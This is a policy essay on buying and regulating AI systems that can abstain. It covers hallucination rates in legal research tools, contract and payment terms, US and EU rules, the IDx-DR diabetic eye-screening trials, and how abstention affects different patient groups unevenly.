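The vendor should supply all three shares and the definition of "wrong" behind them. Ask Practical Law AI would look as good as Lexis+ AI on the hallucinated share alone. The definition matters because LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim was true only in the sense that its citations linked to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. As they point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be "hallucination-free" in this sense. For legal work, the contract should count an answer as wrong if its source doesn't support it.

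The buyer should ask for the shares of correct and wrong answers at two or more stated confidence thresholds. Suppose a vendor reports 70 correct and 15 wrong answers per hundred questions at a threshold of 50%, and 60 correct and 5 wrong at 90%. Only half of the 20 extra answers at the lower threshold are correct, so a buyer whose own threshold is 75% should use the higher one. If the results barely differ, changing the threshold has little effect and the buyer will need an outside check.

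Policy refusals and technical failures each need a separate column. In the Vals AI test, technical faults kept Counsel Stack from answering four questions and Midpage from answering three, and those missing responses don't measure either product's knowledge.

A confidence score with every answer lets the buyer set the threshold for abstaining and draw a risk–coverage curve from its own test. If the vendor can't supply scores, the buyer should add the cost of a substitute, such as asking each question twice, to the model's price.

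The contract should also fix the version of the whole product, not just the underlying model. That includes its prompts, search system, safety filters and any substitute model. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses changed during their study, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a new model or the vendor's own engineering.

The contract should let the buyer run automated tests and share the results. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, so researchers had to paste in each question by hand.

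### An acceptance test in euros

In an acceptance test, the buyer runs the product on questions the vendor hasn't seen and pays only if the result meets an agreed standard. A useless product can meet either of the obvious standards, a minimum accuracy or a maximum share of wrong answers. The table applies both standards to the firm that pays €10 for a deferral and €40 for an error.

| Per 100 questions | Cost of errors and deferrals | At least 75% correct | At most 5% wrong | Cost of at most €600 |
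|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | €570 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Argon | €583 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A model with 75 right and 25 wrong | €1,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A model that never answers | €1,000 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The last two models save the firm nothing, yet each meets one of the simple standards. A limit on cost rules out both and allows the two useful ones. A buyer who can tolerate only a certain number of serious errors can add that number as a second limit.

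A buyer should count the cost of checking answers as part of the tool's price. Suppose a law firm spends €60 on research when a tool gives no answer, and loses an average of €240 on each wrong answer even though its staff check every one. Based on Lexis+ AI's 2024 results, the tool would save the firm about €860 per hundred questions before checking costs. At €10 per check, checking the 82 answers would cost €820, nearly all of that saving.

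The contract should also specify who settles disputes about the answer key. The government list that Afane and colleagues used takes a team of lawyers more than six months to compile, and it still had gaps. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83% against the original list and 92% after they corrected it. They corrected it only where STARA appeared to be wrong, so the commercial tools may deserve higher scores too. In an acceptance test, every correction to the key should apply to all the products.

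The vendor will see the test questions as soon as the buyer submits them. It could then fix the product's errors on those questions without improving the product more generally, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training or tuning on the questions. The buyer should also hold some questions back for later tests, as Magesh and colleagues did with half of theirs.

### Retesting after an update

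The buyer should rerun the test after every update, since a newer version isn't always more reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that citation hallucinations didn't fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

This is practical only if the vendor announces changes in advance and keeps the old version running while the buyer tests the new one. If the new version fails, the buyer should be able to stay on the old one for a fixed period or leave without a charge. Many vendors build on another company's model and can't promise more notice than they get themselves, so a buyer should ask what that company has promised the vendor.

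### Paying for answers

After a product passes a good acceptance test, the vendor can often still change how readily it answers, and the payment terms can give the vendor a reason to do so. Suppose the firm pays €2 for each answered question. At its benchmark operating point, Argon answers 50.5 questions in a hundred, which earns its vendor €101. If the vendor makes it guess at the rest, it earns €200. If 20% of those guesses are right, as with GPT-5 mini earlier, the firm's own costs rise by €1,089, from €583 to €1,672, on top of the extra €99 in fees.

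| Vendor's income per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 | Argon | Argon made to guess | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 per answer | €182 | €101 | €200 | €0 |
| €2 per correct answer | €158 | €97 | €116 | €0 |
| €150 flat, less €6 per wrong answer | €78 | €137 | −€101 | €150 |
| €2 per correct answer, less €6 per wrong one | €86 | €83 | −€134 | €0 |

Paying only for correct answers rewards guessing, for the same reason that accuracy scoring does. A flat fee with deductions for errors rewards abstaining instead, because the vendor earns the most if the product never answers.

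The terms in the last row avoid both problems. An answer with probability p of being right earns the vendor 2p − 6(1 − p), or 8p − 6, on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, the firm's own confidence threshold. In general, the deduction for a wrong answer should be L times the payment for a correct one. The vendor's income is then a fixed share of what the product saves the firm, here one fifth.

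Nobody can grade every answer, so the payment must be based on a random sample. With 1,000 graded questions, chance could move Fable's fee of €0.86 per question by about €0.16 either way. A vendor may reasonably refuse that risk, but the firm can reduce it without changing the incentive. For example, it could pay €0.43 for every question, answered or not, then add €1 for each correct answer and deduct €3 for each wrong one. Fable's fee would still average €0.86 per question, but it would vary half as much by chance.

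Since the buyer gains from marking answers as wrong, someone independent should grade them or at least settle disputes. The contract should also define which cases count, because otherwise the buyer could send the product only the hardest ones.

### US federal purchasing rules

The US government has moved towards making honesty about uncertainty a condition of purchase. An executive order of July 2025, best known for its ban on "woke AI", sets two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking, for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

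In memo M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must include terms on both principles in new contracts for language models, and should add them to existing contracts where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

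At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask what system instructions the model has for responding when information is incomplete, which outputs the safety filters restrict, and how the model scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. It should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

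The memo sets no limit on wrong answers and doesn't require any test of whether a model abstains when it should. An agency may ask for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy, but it doesn't have to get all three shares or results at a stated threshold. A model that attached a warning to every answer might satisfy the clause on uncertainty without helping anyone decide which answers to trust. In a commentary on the memo, Hickok (2026) also criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

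The order's duty to acknowledge uncertainty has another gap. It covers questions on which reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but a model can also lack information that is well documented. The questions in AA-Omniscience, for example, all have known answers. A model that makes up an answer violates the order's general requirement of truthfulness, but the duty to acknowledge uncertainty doesn't clearly apply. A better contract term would require the model to abstain when its chance of being right is below a stated threshold.

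The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has proposed a more detailed clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the first draft, issued in March, covered change management, performance standards, data and intellectual property. It would also have overridden vendors' own terms on AI. After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft in June that mainly protects government data. Its terms include a ban on training models with that data and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gave the views of government suppliers.

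Two parts of the June draft would help a buyer who wants to test for abstention. If an agency's test questions count as government data, the ban on training should stop the vendor from using them to train its next model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the obligations also extend to every company in the supply chain, including developers that have no contract with the government. Buyers could use the same kind of clause to make a developer give notice of model updates.

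California's approach focuses on the people who use the tools. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the state requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The State Bar has also proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Such rules apply whichever product a court or lawyer uses, whereas the federal rules depend on what the vendor discloses. But they don't show which product needs the least checking, so a court choosing between two tools would still have to measure their errors.

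### Buyers too small to run a test

Few small organisations can do all this. Even Paul Weiss, one of the largest US law firms, tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing "hard metrics" because checking the output took so much work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024).

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose that grading two products on 1,000 cases costs €20,000. In the earlier invented test, the firm that loses €100 on each error saved €1.70 per case by choosing the better model. With 2,000 cases a year, it would save €3,400 a year, so the test would take about six years to pay for itself, and the products would have changed long before then.

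If 50 similar offices share the test, each pays €400. Each office can apply its own penalty for errors to the published shares, but the offices need to have similar questions. An office with unusual work should also try a few dozen of its own cases to see whether the shared results are badly off.

Some questions for shared tests already exist. Several large law firms, including Paul Weiss, supplied the questions for the Vals AI comparison, and Magesh and colleagues have published half of theirs. Shared questions lose value as vendors learn them and the law changes, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks.

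Small buyers can also purchase together. A large group has the bargaining power to get fixed versions and testing rights that a vendor would refuse to a single office. GSA could negotiate for federal agencies by adding a measured test to its clause, and a bar association or a group of hospitals could negotiate for its members.

An independent evaluator saves buyers from doing the grading. In Vals AI's tests, vendors didn't see the questions in advance, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing which product had written it. But Vals AI discloses that at least one vendor it tested is also a customer, and its withdrawal rule lets vendors hide bad results. Magesh and colleagues would prefer an arbiter like the US standards agency NIST, which tests facial recognition products from many vendors, but wrote in 2025 that the legal field had none. Until the field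 has one, a group of buyers can stop vendors from hiding bad results by considering only vendors that agree, before the test begins, to have their results published.

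## What should a regulator require?

A regulator should require vendors to account for every test case, including those the system declined, and require deployers to justify how readily their system abstains. If the only rule is a limit on errors, a system can meet it by hardly ever answering, while a minimum number of answers encourages guessing. Screening for diabetic eye disease is a good example, because US regulators have since 2018 dealt with a screening AI that can decline a case.

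### How rejecting poor photographs can raise accuracy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. An AI screening device analyses photographs of a patient's eyes and reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. If the photographs are too blurred or dark, it gives no result. Two figures describe the device's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

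Suppose a device screens 200 patients who have the disease and flags 160 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Fifty of the 200 have poor photographs, and the device flags only 20 of those. The vendor then adds a filter that rejects all poor photographs, and leaves the rejected patients out of the calculation. The device now flags 140 of the remaining 150, so its sensitivity rises to 93%, although it flags 20 fewer patients than before.

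Whether the filter helps patients depends on what the clinic does with the 50. If it refers them all to a specialist, 190 of the 200 will get a referral, compared with 160 before. If it sends them home, only 140 will.

### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at 10 primary care practices, funded by its manufacturer. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the device after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider images of the same patients' eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded those images to provide the reference diagnosis.

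The device gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, or 96.1%. Among those 819, it flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, the published sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the company had discussed with the FDA.

Those figures leave out the 33 patients whose photographs the device rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. The table shows three ways to add them back to the unadjusted counts.

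| The 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as referred | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| Counted as sent home | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Counted as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |

If clinics sent the rejected patients home, the device would miss the 85% target, though it would still pass the trial's formal test, which only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75%. The paper also gives a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% and specificity of 89.8%, calculated by assuming that the device was wrong about all 40 patients in a different group, those with no reference diagnosis.

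FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, tells clinics to retest or refer every patient who gets no result. When clinics do this, the second row applies, and rejection takes specialists' time but doesn't cause disease to be missed. Some referred patients may not see a specialist, though, since fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues.

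The high coverage also took extra work by staff. More than a third of patients needed further attempts at the photographs, and about a quarter got a result only after staff dilated their pupils with eye drops. A clinic that skipped the drops might get results for only three quarters of its patients.

### Seven systems and two hospitals

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven systems from five companies on images of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, without excluding poor-quality photographs. If a system couldn't read a patient's photographs, it had to refer the patient.

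The seven systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the hospitals' original gradings. On a smaller set that experts graded again, only one system did about as well as the hospitals' own graders on both measures. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier studies got better results partly because many removed poor-quality images. Their test was also harder than the IDx-DR trial because the systems had to detect even mild disease.

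The hospitals' graders couldn't read the photographs from 16.2% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta. The Atlanta hospital routinely dilated patients' pupils, trained its photographers extensively and retook poor photographs. Coverage therefore depends on the clinic as well as the device, and a vendor's coverage figure from a well-run trial may not hold elsewhere.

Both the trials and the cameras have changed since these results. When the company submitted a later version of its device, the share of patients who get a result was a primary endpoint alongside sensitivity and specificity, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Kubin,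 Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, also used a handheld camera, on 156 patients. Most recently, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated a rival system in three trials with over 1,200 patients. A regulator can't assume that 96% coverage on one camera carries over to another, so each new combination of system and camera needs its own count of rejected patients.

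### Reporting the cases without a result

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding results that are neither positive nor negative is likely to bias the performance figures. One option it offers is to calculate the figures twice, counting all such results first as positive and then as negative. The second and third rows of the table above show these two calculations.

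FDA also recommends reporting how many people the researchers planned to test, tested, included and left out, and how many unclear results occurred among patients with and without the condition. The breakdown of unclear results is the most useful because it lets readers recalculate the figures under their own assumptions. Readers could do this for IDx-DR only because the paper disclosed that 10 of the 33 rejected patients had the disease.

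The usual table for a diagnostic test has four cells, for positive and negative results in people with and without the disease. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) proposed adding two cells for results that are neither positive nor negative. A stricter method counts every unclear result as an error, as in the appendicitis study that EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* uses as an example. This is a good stress test, but it estimates harm poorly because it treats an abstention as no better than a wrong diagnosis.

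For a language model, the equivalent is to report how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly and doesn't answer, with separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. A regulator could require this without deciding how cautious a model should be.

In January 2025, FDA went further in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommending that manufacturers report performance at different operating points, with results for patient subgroups at each, and explain how they chose any thresholds. If a hospital can change the operating point, users should be able to tell which one is in use. These recommendations are not binding, and FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

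### Accuracy and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, but it is less specific about abstention. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the system's limitations, circumstances that could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

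None of the three articles mentions coverage or an abstention rate. Declarations of accuracy could therefore be misleading, because "accuracy" could mean the share of all questions that the model answers correctly or the share of its answers that are correct.

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 answers a larger share of all questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon is right on a larger share of the questions it answers, so each provider could truthfully declare the figure that favours its model. The Act's requirement to state the metric helps only if the buyer notices that the two figures measure different things. A technical standard could fix this by requiring providers to report both figures together with coverage, but no standard under the Act seems to require abstention rates yet.

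Article 14 has a similar gap, because it sets no limit on the number of deferred cases sent to a reviewer or on the reviewer's error rate. A deployer could put a competent person in charge of those cases and still send them far more than anyone could review carefully.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties, shortly before they were due to take effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date probably applies to an eye-screening system. Many uses of a language model, such as answering customers' questions about a product, aren't high-risk under the Act, so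 these duties won't apply to them.

### Four rules and how to game them

To control how a model balances errors against abstentions, a regulator could cap the share of wrong answers, set a minimum coverage, make vendors publish the whole risk–coverage curve, or make deployers justify their chosen threshold. The limits in the table are only examples.

| Rule | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Easiest way to game it |
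|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 wrong answers per 100 questions | Fails, with 12 | Passes, with 2.2 | Abstain more, or add easy questions |
| At least 80 answers per 100 questions | Passes, with 91 | Fails, with 50.5 | Guess |
| Publish the risk–coverage curve | Allowed | Allowed | Pick flattering test questions |
| Justify the threshold | Favoured at penalties below 3.1 | Favoured at penalties from 3.1 to 22 | Pick convenient cost estimates |

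A cap on wrong answers favours Argon, but a model that never answers also passes, as it would in an acceptance test. A vendor can also pass by changing the mix of questions. With three easy questions for every hard one, as in the earlier example of a firm's workload, Fable gives only 3 wrong answers per hundred and meets the cap with no change to the model. A cap therefore works only if the regulator controls the test, and even then it does not cover what happens to the unanswered questions.

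A minimum coverage requirement favours Fable and can make a careful model harmful. To reach 80 answers per hundred questions, Argon would have to guess at about 30 that it now declines. If 20% of those guesses were right, as with GPT-5 mini, it would have about 54 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. At a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, its score would fall from 42 to −23, which is worse than using no model. The maker of an eye-screening device could similarly meet a coverage requirement by accepting blurred photographs.

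Combining the two rules stops both tricks, because a model that gives at least 80 answers with at most 5 wrong must get at least 75 right. But neither Fable nor Argon meets both limits, so the regulator would have banned two models that are each better than nothing for many users. Regulators should therefore consider what people would get without the AI when they set any fixed limit. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. A minimum sensitivity of 90% would have kept IDx-DR out of clinics where the alternative was much worse, or where patients got no examination at all.

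Publishing the curve helps whichever model has confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones, and it lets each deployer look up the operating point it needs. A vendor could still choose easy questions, set the threshold using the same questions it reports results on, or show a curve for settings the product doesn't offer. Testing every vendor's model on the same unseen questions would prevent most of this. The harder problem is that the curve is useful only to people who can read it, and publishing it doesn't oblige deployers to choose a sensible point on it.

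Requiring the deployer to justify the threshold fills that gap, since it has to estimate how harmful errors and deferrals are and show that its choice follows from those estimates. This rule favours whichever model suits the use, but it is also the easiest to satisfy with wishful estimates. In the drug-dose example, claiming that staff catch 99% of wrong doses instead of 90% cuts the penalty from 28 to 3.2. A deployer that had already chosen Fable could work backwards to a catch rate that justifies it.

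The regulator can make that harder by requiring deployers to measure the figures that matter most, include harm to patients or customers, and write down their estimates before seeing the models' results. Together with published curves, this approach seems the best of the four for most uses. A cap is still worth adding for errors that could cause serious injury, provided somebody also checks what happens to the cases the model declines.

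### When abstention helps some groups more than others

All four rules can be met on average while one group of people does badly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five image and text datasets and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Overall accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little.

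On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the share of cases answered from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The gap between them therefore grew from 12 points to 20. On a test of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, abstention lowered accuracy for the worst group.

Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on a group when the model is confident in its errors about that group. Suppose it gives ten answers about members of the group, six of them right with low confidence and four wrong with high confidence. A threshold that removes the three least confident answers leaves three right and four wrong, so accuracy drops from 60% to 43%.

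Confident errors like these arise when a model has learned a shortcut. In one of the five datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy for every group when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups without abstention. This partial remedy requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and a deployer who buys a finished model can't apply it. The researchers also chose datasets on which models were known to learn shortcuts, so the results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Current language models can still have uneven error rates.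 The OpenAI model in the multilingual test described earlier was wrong far more often in Urdu than in English, even when it answered the same share of questions in each.

A study of school mathematics looks more reassuring. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Each model deferred its most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher. The share deferred was between 16% and 23% in each of four student ability groups, and it was lowest for the weakest students.

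Mitton and colleagues call the even abstention rate fair because the models don't hand weak students to teachers by default, but an even rate doesn't guarantee even accuracy. If predictions about weak students are wrong more often, those students need more deferrals than the others. The study used data from one platform, didn't test the models in a classroom, and grouped students by ability, not by language or disability. Its results don't contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the answers that were kept. A regulator should ask for both the abstention rate and the accuracy of the kept answers for each group.

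The IDx-DR trial shows why the abstention rate matters by itself. Of the 892 patients who completed the trial, 73 (about 8%) had no usable result from either the device or the reference readers.

| Patients | Left out of the analysis |
|---|---|
| White | 6% |
| Black | 13% |
| Under 65 | 6% |
| 65 or older | 12% |
| Clear or artificial lens | 5% |
| Clouded lens, or one the readers couldn't grade | 29% |

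Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only in the condition of the lens, but a simple comparison of the Black and white patients shows a gap that chance would produce only about once in a thousand trials. The device may not have caused this gap, because it rejected only 33 of the 73 excluded patients, and the other 40 lacked a reference diagnosis. The paper doesn't break down the 33 by group, and a regulator would need that breakdown. If a device often rejects older patients with cataracts, they face most of the extra appointments, and most of the risk if nobody follows up.

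### One threshold for a whole sector?

A regulator could set the threshold itself rather than only ask for a justification. The strongest reason is that deployers often don't bear the consequences of their errors, as with the hospital that counted only its own costs. A common threshold would also spare small clinics a calculation they can't do well, and a patient's risk would no longer depend on which clinic is nearest.

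But the consequences of a mistake vary widely within a sector. At that hospital, the penalty for a wrong dose at night was less than half the daytime penalty. Health systems differ even on eye screening, a narrow task. Lee and colleagues note that the veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, while many other systems refer only those with moderate disease or worse. A system with few specialists has good reason to refer only the more serious cases.

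A single threshold for all deployers can lead some of them to use a model that suits them poorly. Suppose one deployer has a penalty of 1 and another has a penalty of 9. If the threshold led both to use Argon, the first would score about 21 points lower per hundred questions than with Fable. If it led both to use Fable, the second would score about 58 points lower than with Argon. If deferrals are similarly burdensome, a threshold that is too lax therefore does more harm in this example than one that is too strict, which is an argument for a cautious default.

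The regulator would also have to define the threshold by measured accuracy. A rule that lets a model answer only when it is at least 90% confident would mean little for a model as overconfident as Gemini 3 Flash was on expert questions. A workable rule would set a minimum accuracy for the least confident answers a system still gives, and require the deployer to show on graded cases that the system meets it.

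Fixing the threshold makes most sense for a single task with serious and fairly uniform harms. IDx-DR had one task, and its maker locked the threshold before the trial, so FDA could evaluate the product as clinics would use it. A general language model has thousands of uses, and no regulator could set a sensible threshold for each. For products in between, such as a tool that answers questions about medicines, the regulator could approve several operating points, each with its own test results, and let a hospital choose among them if it explains its choice. FDA's draft guidance already allows for devices with several predefined operating points.
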